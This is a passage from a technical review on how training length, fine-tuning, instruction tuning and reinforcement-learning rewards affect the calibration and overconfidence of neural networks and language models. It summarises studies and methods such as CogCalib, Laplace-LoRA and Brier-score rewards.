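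Tan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden reward for entropy. The weights SAM reaches by moving uphill usually give the correct class a lower probability. If that probability is $p$ at the original weights and $\tilde p$ at the shifted ones, they prove that

$$-\ln\tilde p\;\ge\;-\ln p-\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p}\,H(p)+H(\tilde p)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with the given probability. The middle term resembles the entropy bonus in the inequality for focal loss, and its weight grows late in training. But the inequality is weak. With $p=0.99$ and $\tilde p=0.97$, the right-hand side is about −0.02, and a log loss can never be negative anyway. The evidence that SAM limits overconfidence therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

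## Language models fine-tuned on question answering

Most of the image networks in the earlier experiments started from random weights, so their first answers were no better than chance. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text when fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning continues its training on a small set of examples, such as a few thousand science questions with their answers. The model may answer many of these questions correctly from the start, and this seems to have a large effect on whether longer training makes it overconfident.

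### LoRA and the confidence of an answer

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory when there are billions of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

For a $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. With $r=8$, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts the kind of change that fine-tuning can make, but not its size, because the entries of $A$ and $B$ can keep growing. LoRA alone therefore doesn't stop the logits from becoming too large.

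A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. On a question with four options labelled A to D, the model's answer is the most probable letter, and its confidence is the probability of that letter. Fine-tuning with log loss on the correct letter works much like training an image classifier with four classes.

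Free-text answers have no single probability of this kind. A common substitute is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is 0.36, but the geometric mean is 0.71. It avoids penalising long answers, but it doesn't estimate the chance that the answer is right, so the ECE of free-text answers is harder to interpret.

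### Smaller language models, 2020 to 2023

Early results were reassuring. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that are tiny by current standards, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and commonsense reasoning. Both were well calibrated on test data similar to their training data. On unfamiliar data, they were significantly better calibrated than an older model without pretraining, which was overconfident. But good calibration after fine-tuning doesn't show whether calibration was improving or worsening when training stopped.

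Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, studied how calibration changes during fine-tuning. They varied six factors, including the number of training steps, and found that confidence kept rising whether the predictions were right or wrong. A simple formula shows why the wrong answers matter. If $A$ is accuracy, and $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the mean confidences in right and wrong answers, the overconfidence gap is

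$$\text{gap}=(1-A)\,c_{\text{wrong}}-A\,(1-c_{\text{right}})$$

If accuracy stays at 80% while confidence rises from 90% to 97% on right answers and from 60% to 88% on wrong ones, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grows from 4 to 15.2 percentage points. Confidence below 100% on right answers can only reduce this gap, so the gap divided by the error rate gives a lower limit for the average confidence in wrong answers.

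Chen and colleagues also tested methods that collect extra data to teach a model to estimate its confidence reasonably. These methods significantly reduced the model's confidence in wrong predictions, so training does not inevitably raise that confidence.

*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) offers another explanation, arguing that changing all the weights during fine-tuning makes the model lose features that support good calibration. It found that RoBERTa was well calibrated at its original task of filling in hidden words.

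### Known and unknown questions

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how calibration depends on what a model could do before fine-tuning. They used LoRA to fine-tune an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions.

First, they sorted the training questions with a method called SliCK. For each question, they gave the model ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. They recorded its most probable answers and also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5. A question counted as known if the most probable answer was right with every prompt, and as unknown if no answer was ever right. They left out the questions in between.

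"Unknown" is a slightly misleading name for this second group. Sixteen random guesses among four options would all be wrong only about 1% of the time, so a question the model never got right is more likely to be one where it was consistently biased toward a wrong answer.

They then built six training sets of equal size, with ratios of unknown to known questions of 5:0, 4:1, 3:2, 2:3, 1:4 and 0:5. Test accuracy varied irregularly between the sets, but calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose. Replacing just a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made calibration worse. The same trend appeared on two test sets from other sources.

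The training curves show how the difference arose. When training used only known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. When it used only unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together and stayed close. This is unusually direct evidence for the two-curve hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues plotted mean confidence itself. The two runs also had the same number of steps and questions, which is evidence that the number of steps alone doesn't determine the result.

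Training on known questions also made confidence less useful for spotting mistakes. The model's average confidence was above 85% on both right and wrong answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence didn't help separate the two. The model's AUROC was 0.77 at step 600, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

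Across three runs with different random seeds, the standard deviations of these average confidences were below 2 percentage points at step 600. Earlier in training they reached 6.7 points for the unknown questions, so small differences early in those curves mean little.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect of known questions in three other models, on mathematics questions and on medical questions with free-text answers. It also appeared with full fine-tuning, so it doesn't depend on LoRA.

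### Why known questions raise confidence

In the logistic regression example with fixed answers, the slope of the loss was confidence minus accuracy on the training examples. Accuracy on the known questions is 100% before fine-tuning begins, so training raises confidence from the first step. On the unknown questions, accuracy starts at zero, so training has to lower the probability of the model's preferred answers before it can raise that of the correct ones.

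This suggests that part of the effect comes from how the questions were selected. A model that is always right on its training questions would be perfectly calibrated on them at 100% confidence. That confidence is too high on the test questions, which include both known and unknown ones, because the model gets some of them wrong. Ordinary training data also include both kinds. When Wang and colleagues trained on a random sample of OpenBookQA, ECE stayed between the values for the known and unknown sets throughout training.

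The run on unknown questions may also have been too short to show the full effect. At the reported LoRA batch size of 2, 600 steps cover 1,200 questions, counting repeats. Once the model had learned all the correct answers, higher confidence would lower the log loss on these questions too. Training on unknown questions may therefore delay overconfidence rather than prevent it, and a longer run could test this.

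The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that language models will be well calibrated after pretraining or fine-tuning with log loss, which seems to conflict with these results. Its reasoning resembles that of Błasiok and colleagues, so the prediction may not hold for new questions when the model has overfitted a small training set.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) also report in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that fine-tuned models often become overconfident, especially after training on small datasets.

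### Deleting known questions, and CogCalib

Wang and colleagues removed known questions from the training data, but this did not reliably improve calibration. Removing 25% of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge and worsened it on OpenBookQA. Accuracy improved on both as they removed known questions, so those questions were contributing little to the task.

Their own method, CogCalib, keeps all the questions but limits confidence on the known ones. It uses the loss

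$$\mathcal{L}=\text{log loss}+I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ is an extra term that limits confidence, such as label smoothing, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. $I$ is 1 if the log loss on the correct answer is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A low loss means the model already gives the correct answer a high probability, so CogCalib can check the loss instead of repeating the slow sorting with ten prompts.

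The method starts with a short period of ordinary fine-tuning, because an answer in an unfamiliar format can have a high loss even if the model could produce its content. It then finds the loss threshold that best separates questions the model currently answers correctly from those it doesn't, and updates this threshold during training. The threshold separated the two groups with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice questions and about 84% on free-text questions.

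The table compares ordinary fine-tuning of Llama3-8B with the version of CogCalib that uses label smoothing. WinoGrande tests commonsense reasoning, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

| Data | Training questions | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary ECE | CogCalib accuracy | CogCalib ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 11.2% | 85.6% | 2.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 4.8% |
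| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 78.0% | 20.5% | 80.1% | 8.9% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5% | 14.8% | 84.5% | 4.1% |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 9.5% | 90.2% | 2.0% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, ECE was between 74% and 96% of the error rate. If all of this calibration error came from overconfidence, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was at least that high. The ARC-Challenge result is close to the result at the end of Xie and colleagues' Llama3-8B run.

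In the two WinoGrande rows, training the model on nearly four times as many questions reduced ECE from 20.5% to 14.8%, but ECE remained at about 95% of the error rate. The larger set made the model more accurate, but not noticeably less confident when it was wrong.

CogCalib lowered ECE on all five datasets without reducing accuracy. On OpenBookQA, the version with margin-based smoothing also reduced the ECE of Llama2-13B from 20.9% to 6.1%, of Mistral-7B from 25.9% to 12.7%, and of Qwen2.5-7B from 8.5% to 3.8%. Calibration improved on questions from other sources too. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 23.4% on psychology questions with ordinary training and 14.8% with the label-smoothing version of CogCalib.

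Restricting the extra term to known questions seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues applied it to every question, or to a random selection the same size as the set of known questions, accuracy fell. In another test on medical questions, limiting confidence on unknown questions made the model worse at other tasks, while limiting it on known questions made little difference.

But as the model learns, more questions fall below the threshold, and CogCalib treats them as known even if the model could not answer them at the start. Part of the improvement may therefore come from limiting confidence on any question the model has learned, as focal loss does, rather than from identifying what it already knew before fine-tuning.

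The results also depend more on the strength of the extra term in some versions of the method than in others. With an entropy penalty, ECE on ARC-Challenge was 7.2% at a strength of 0.1, but above 15% at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.125. ECE varied much less with margin-based smoothing.

The comparison with temperature scaling probably favours CogCalib as well. Temperature scaling reduced ECE on OpenBookQA only from 11.2% to 9.9%. This is surprisingly little, because a high enough temperature can lower average confidence to match accuracy on the data used to fit it.

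Full fine-tuning gave a much higher ECE than LoRA on ARC-Challenge, 29.8% against 16.5%. Its accuracy was also much lower, 66.8% against 81.4%, and ECE was about 90% of the error rate in both cases. The learning rates and batch sizes differed too, so the comparison is weak evidence for the idea that changing all the weights destroys useful features.

### Twelve confidence scores and a measure of ranking

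*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found no such consistent deterioration. It fine-tuned six models, from the small BART Base to the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5-14B, on three tasks: translation from English to Afrikaans, questions about short passages of text, and mathematical word problems. It computed twelve confidence scores for each of the 18 combinations of model and task, making 216 cases.

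Some of the scores use token probabilities, such as their average logarithm or their entropy. Others compare three answers that the model generates with dropout switched on. If the answers are similar, the model counts as more confident. Three other scores combine both approaches.

The study couldn't use ordinary ECE throughout, because a translation isn't simply right or wrong. It used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. To compute PRR, one removes the outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with two others:

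$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

$\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}}$ is the area when the confidence score sets the order of the outputs. $\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}$ is the area for a random order, and $\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}$ is the area when the worst outputs come first. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

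PRR depends only on the order of the confidences. Suppose a model answers four questions with confidences of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and only the first two answers are right. Its PRR is 1, and its mean confidence of 45% is close to its accuracy of 50%. If the confidences rose to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the PRR would still be 1, but the model would be 47.5 points overconfident. PRR measures how well confidence ranks the outputs, although the paper describes it as a measure of calibration. A change in PRR therefore neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis.

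After fine-tuning, PRR was worse in 112 of the 216 cases and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the cases that got worse and 47 of those that improved. The paper concludes that the direction of change is unpredictable.

That even split is partly a result of how the scores are defined. High average probability means high confidence, but high entropy means low confidence, and the paper does not reverse the sign of scores like entropy. On the passage questions, for example, BART's PRR rose by 0.63 for average token probability and fell by 0.64 for average token entropy. These changes reflect nearly the same improvement, but the second counts as a decline.

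Average token probability alone improved in 13 of the 18 combinations. This count is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For BART on the mathematical problems, one table gives a fall of 0.47 in PRR, while another shows almost no change, from 0 to 0.02.

### Changes from one epoch to the next

Between the first epoch and the end of training, PRR fell in 110 of the 216 cases, but only two of these falls were statistically significant. There is therefore little evidence that training beyond the first epoch reliably harmed or helped the ranking.

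In a separate run of ten epochs, PRR rose and fell irregularly, with average falls of up to 0.29 from one epoch to the next. Which score worked best could also change during training. When Qwen 2.5-14B learned to translate, the ratio between the probabilities of its best and lower-ranked candidates worked well in the early epochs, but the sum of the candidates' probabilities worked better later. Some of this movement is probably chance, since the translation test had only 253 sentences and the largest of nine epoch-to-epoch changes will often look large.

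The study also varied the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000. With the number of epochs fixed, this made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 cases, but more examples also meant more training steps. With the number of steps fixed at 2,500, the difference was significant in only 13 cases. Much of the apparent effect of dataset size may therefore have come from the length of training.

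The evidence closest to the hypothesis comes from changes in individual outputs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* calls an output relatively overconfident if its confidence rose while its quality fell, and relatively underconfident if the opposite happened. When average token probability was the confidence score, relative overconfidence was more common than relative underconfidence in 13 of the 18 combinations. For Llama 3.1-8B on the passage questions, 51% of outputs became relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. In translation with Flan-T5, however, only 2% became relatively overconfident and 80% relatively underconfident.

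From one epoch to the next, confidence rose for 51% to 68% of outputs, depending on the model and task. The paper describes this as an upward push on most outputs regardless of their quality, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' earlier finding. But values near 51% could mean that confidence fell for almost as many outputs as it rose for. The upward trend is clearer in the paper's plots of average probability for BART and Llama 3.1-8B over ten epochs.

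Relative underconfidence was usually more common than relative overconfidence when the score was based on agreement between answers. The score's sign may again explain this, because the paper defines the score so that a higher value means less agreement.

Confidence can change without a change in quality partly because fine-tuning makes some outputs more typical of the training data, and an answer that follows a familiar pattern can still be wrong. BART's confidence was slightly higher on passage questions and mathematical problems that resembled its training examples.

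The study also tested the scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in 35 of 72 cases. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the wrong answer with a score of 0.70. These scores had been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they are not probabilities that the answers are right. Still, a user who relied on them would have trusted the wrong answer more.

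### Averaging over possible LoRA weights

While CogCalib changes the training loss, Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA changes how a model uses its LoRA weights. Ordinary fine-tuning produces one set of weights, although many similar sets would fit a small dataset about equally well. Laplace-LoRA represents the uncertainty about which set is right with a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights, and it considerably improved the calibration of fine-tuned models.

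A question with two options shows how it lowers confidence. Suppose that the difference between their logits has a mean of $m$ and a variance of $v$ over the possible weights. The average probability of the preferred answer is then approximately

$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

With $m=5$ and $v=0$, confidence is 99.3%. With $v=9$, it falls to about 91%. Unlike a single temperature, this correction can differ between questions, because $v$ is larger where the outputs from the possible weights vary more.

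The width of the distribution depends on how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights. As this curvature falls late in training, the distribution widens, up to a preset limit, and the correction becomes stronger. In principle, Laplace-LoRA could therefore offset some of the confidence added by longer training, though it doesn't stop the logits from growing.

A 2026 method, *Bayesian-LoRA*, addresses the same problem by linking LoRA to sparse Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

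## Language models in pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on question answering reuses a few thousand questions, whereas in pretraining the model learns to predict the next token across hundreds of billions of tokens and sees most of them only once. Developers then usually add instruction tuning, which teaches the model to respond to requests, and some form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Each stage makes training longer but also changes the data and the training objective. Comparing the stages helps to separate the effect of longer training from the effects of these other changes.

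### Pythia from step 256 to step 143,000

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) made an early study of all these stages in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. For pretraining, they used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from the whole training run. They tested the version with 1.4 billion weights at steps 256 and 512, at every doubling from step 2,000 to 128,000, and at the last step, 143,000.

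On held-out text, next-token accuracy and ECE both improved quickly at first. Accuracy then kept rising, while ECE stayed low for the rest of training. The overconfidence gap can't exceed ECE, so it must have stayed small too. Calibration did not get worse in this ordinary training run, which counts against the claim that longer training generally makes networks overconfident. Increasing model size also did little harm to calibration. All eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, had an ECE below 10% on this task, whereas the larger ResNets of 2017 were clearly worse calibrated than the smaller ones.

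The second test was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, but ECE kept falling. ECE can fall without any gain in knowledge, because a model that gives every option 25% is well calibrated on questions it can't answer. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Pythia models were no more accurate on these questions, but were less confident in their answers. If longer training had the same effect, the model became less overconfident without learning anything useful about the subjects.

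At the last checkpoint, ECE on MMLU rose again. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason but leave it as a hypothesis, since Pythia has no later checkpoints. The rise came in the last tenth of a single run, so it may be chance. Overfitting would also be surprising because the whole run is roughly one pass through the training text. Zhu and colleagues call every 1,000 steps an epoch, but 1,000 steps cover only about 2 billion of the run's 300 billion tokens.

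### Why unrepeated text limits confidence

Training on unrepeated text should limit a language model's confidence for the same reason that fresh pictures of cars and trucks did. Each batch is new to the model, so minimizing the log loss lowers confidence whenever confidence exceeds accuracy.

Text is a harder test than those pictures, because it often has more than one reasonable continuation. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are plausible, so the model has to give each an intermediate probability. The 1.4-billion-weight Pythia also had little chance of memorising all its training text, because it was trained on more than 200 tokens for each of its weights.

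Błasiok and colleagues conjectured that training finds any easy correction to a network's probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends this conjecture to whole answers. For an answer of several words, such a correction is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, which answer it will give.

The paper tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and using the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence. Nearly all the base models, which had only been through pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly. They had from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and the more accurate ones were no better or worse calibrated than the rest. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many of the 50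 samples differed from it.

This argument depends on the text being mostly new. If pretraining repeated a small collection of text many times, the training loss could fall far below the loss on new text. If the argument is right, confidence would then rise, as it did with repeated pictures. The Pythia run doesn't test that case.

### How much a correction still improves base models

If base models were badly overconfident, a correction fitted after training should lower their log loss considerably, as it did for the ResNets. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested this on 45 public base models, including Pythia and two generations of Qwen. They fitted each correction on half of a set of recent web texts and measured the improvement on the other half.

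Adjusting only the probability of the top-ranked token lowered the log loss by at most 0.044%. More flexible corrections, which could change the probability of every token, lowered it by less than 0.34%. By comparison, temperature scaling cut the log loss of the 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth by 23%. A better correction might lower the language models' log loss further, so these small reductions don't prove that the remaining miscalibration is equally small. The ECE of the top-ranked token was between 0.4% and 1.6% for the Pythia models and between 0.6% and 1.3% for the Qwen models.

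Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that predict text one byte at a time. They trained models of six sizes for four lengths of time each, the longest eight times the shortest. Each run had its own complete learning-rate schedule, whereas Pythia's earlier checkpoints come from the middle of one schedule. The table shows how much a flexible correction reduced the models' log loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte. Their total log loss was roughly one to two bits per byte.

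| Weights | Shortest run | 2 times as long | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 2.7 million | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 6.3 million | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 21 million | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 50 million | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 170 million | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The numbers show no consistent growth from left to right, although they should grow if longer training made these models increasingly overconfident. Because the runs differ in length and little else, this is close to a direct test of whether longer training causes overconfidence. But the models are tiny, and their training text came from a collection so large that none of it needed to be repeated.

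### Confidence in newly learned facts

A model could be well calibrated on average only because its confidence rises across all questions and happens to match the rise in its accuracy. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check for this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of three language models, two from the Olmo 3 family and Marin 8B, and picked out the trivia questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another incorrectly.

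If confidence simply rose with training, the later checkpoint would be more confident on all of these questions, including those that only the earlier checkpoint answered correctly. With gained and lost answers weighted equally, the correct answer would then have the higher confidence only half the time. The actual share was between about 63% and 68%, measuring confidence as the probability each model gave its own answer. Confidence therefore partly followed what the models had learned or lost, though far from reliably. The comparison shows the direction in which confidence moved, but not whether it moved by the right amount.

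### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning still uses log loss, but on a small set of requests paired with good responses. Zhu and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs on each of two such sets, cut to the same size. An OpenAI model generated the first set, Alpaca, starting from 175 tasks written by people, and volunteers wrote the second, OpenAssistant.

In almost all of these runs, ECE was higher after more epochs, while accuracy generally stayed stable. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated after one epoch than LLaMA had been before tuning, but then quickly got worse. ECE in image classifiers had also reached an early minimum and then risen. When Zhu and colleagues trained only a LoRA correction, further epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.1 percentage points.

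Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca's responses are less varied, though they admit that this explanation is mostly intuition. It would make sense if training on many similar examples has much the same effect as training repeatedly on the same ones.

Within each of these runs, only the number of epochs changes, so the rise in ECE comes from training longer with the same loss and data. Pretraining used the same loss for far longer without this effect, most likely because its dataset was huge and mostly new, while these runs repeated a small one. Tuning on a single task, such as science questions, led to a similar rise in ECE.

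### Base models and their tuned versions

The language models people use have usually been through more than a few epochs of instruction tuning. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six recent base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested the tuned versions first with the same plain prompt as the base models, then with the chat format, which marks the question as a user's message and the answer as the assistant's.

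| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned accuracy | Tuned ECE | Tuned ECE, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 6.6% | 68.8% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 5.7% | 78.6% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 4.3% | 69.8% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 4.0% | 82.1% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 6.2% | 57.0% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 10.3% | 74.4% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

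Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points and average ECE by 13.1 points, from 6.2% to 19.3%. The chat format added another 2.7 points. They describe their ECE as covering all four options, but some of the accompanying Brier scores are too high for that, so these ECE values are safer to compare with each other than with those from other studies.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) had already shown the same kind of decline in plots of the model's calibration before and after post-training. Such comparisons show that post-training as a whole harms calibration, but not whether its length or its objective is responsible.

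Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the tuned models how likely an answer was to be right. The models gave higher confidence when the answer appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. Training length can't explain this difference, because the same finished model gave both confidences.

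### Training on preferences

Later training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several responses to each request, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then trains to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the rankings, without a separate reward model. Neither method minimises log loss on the correct answer, so the argument for why base models are calibrated no longer applies.

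*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares the base model Mistral-7B with two versions developed from it, one with instruction tuning and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the change of objective caused the miscalibration.

By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found no significant further rise in ECE when they applied RLHF for three epochs to the LLaMA model already tuned on Alpaca. Most of the damage to calibration had come from instruction tuning. But they trained only a LoRA correction during RLHF, and LoRA had also limited the damage from instruction tuning. The model was also already poorly calibrated before RLHF, and GPT-4, rather than people, had ranked the responses. Their result shows that RLHF doesn't have to make calibration worse, but it is weak evidence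 that RLHF is generally harmless.

One explanation for the harm is that training against a reward model teaches a language model to sound confident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

### A reward for being right

For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so developers often use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This too favours overconfidence. Suppose that a model can't tell apart a group of questions for which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time, and that it answers A with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

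$$0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p$$

This is highest at $p=1$, so training pushes the model to answer A every time, even if no question is repeated. Log loss would instead be lowest at the calibrated probability, $p=0.6$.

If the model also states its confidence in words, the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so a right answer earns 1 whether the model calls it certain or a guess.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a single question. They conclude that the best policy always gives one response all the probability, which is slightly too strong, because spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward. Still, nothing in the reward prevents the policy from concentrating on one response.

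They also measured confidence while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common method that samples several responses to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They tested the model on AIME24, a set of competition problems, with eight attempts at each. Mean confidence rose steadily from about 88% to above 98%, and confidence varied less between answers. The overconfident part of ECE rose from 31.2% to 36.2%, even though accuracy improved.

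This is the pattern the hypothesis predicts, in a model that was already overconfident when reinforcement learning began. The rise in confidence is clear, but the rise of 5 points is uncertain because AIME24 has only 30 problems.

Ma and colleagues also argue that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. Correct responses tend to be more confident, so making them more likely also raises average confidence. However, their derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence. In real training, the same update also raises accuracy, and if accuracy rises faster than confidence, the gap between them narrows.

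### Rewarding honest confidence

That happened in an experiment by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. One version trained on the right-or-wrong reward. The other stated a confidence $q$ with each answer and trained on

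$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score on the stated confidence. The table also gives averages over six tasks on which the models had not trained.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
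| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA and raised it on the other tasks. On HotpotQA, the final ECE equaled the error rate, so the model was about as overconfident as it could be. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

The difference between the two sets of tasks comes from accuracy. If the base model was overconfident at every level, training raised its mean confidence from about 93% to nearly 100% on both sets. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it hardly changed on the other tasks, so the gap there grew. Training with the right-or-wrong reward on mathematics problems gave the same pattern, with ECE falling from 39% to 26% on mathematics and rising from 45% to 49% on other tasks.

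The Brier term works because it makes honesty the best policy. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[(p-q)^2+p(1-p)\big]=p^2-(p-q)^2$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Log loss would not work as the penalty. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get exactly 0. The model would therefore do better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

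Damani and colleagues also found that the reward contributed far more to the improvement than the prompt, which told the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When they added such reasoning to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 37% to 34%. When they removed it from the model trained with the Brier term, ECE rose from 3% to 9%.

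When the reward included the Brier term, its correctness and calibration parts both rose smoothly during training. More reinforcement learning steps therefore improved calibration on the training task, whereas more steps with the right-or-wrong reward had made Qwen3-8B more overconfident.

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, but Ma and colleagues found a noticeable loss with the same reward on AIME24. Ma and colleagues' own method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and uses the share of right answers among several attempts as a steadier target for the confidence. On five sets of mathematics problems, it lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 43.5% to 12.8% and matched the accuracy of training with the right-or-wrong reward.

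Even a model trained for calibration may express its confidence coarsely. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence in practice takes only a few values, which limits how finely it can separate likely answers from doubtful ones.

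## Stopping early or rescaling afterwards

Many of the remedies so far change the training loss or the reward. It is simpler to keep an earlier checkpoint, or to finish the run and correct the probabilities with temperature scaling. Which is better depends on how the late epochs changed the network. If they only made its logits too large, temperature scaling fixes the problem by dividing the logits by one number, while stopping early loses whatever else the network learned in those epochs. If they also made the network worse at telling the classes apart, rescaling can't undo that.

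### Calibration error and refinement error

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, separate these effects by splitting log loss into two parts. Take all the examples to which a network gives the same probabilities $p$, and let $C$ be the true frequencies of the classes among them. Then

$$\text{log loss}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k C_k\ln\frac{C_k}{p_k}\Big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k C_k\ln C_k\Big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

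Calibration error here is measured in log loss, so its values aren't comparable with ECE. Refinement error is the uncertainty about the label that remains even for someone who knows how often each label is correct when the network gives a particular output. Part of it comes from pictures that are ambiguous to everyone, and the rest comes from the network giving the same probabilities to pictures whose true probabilities differ.

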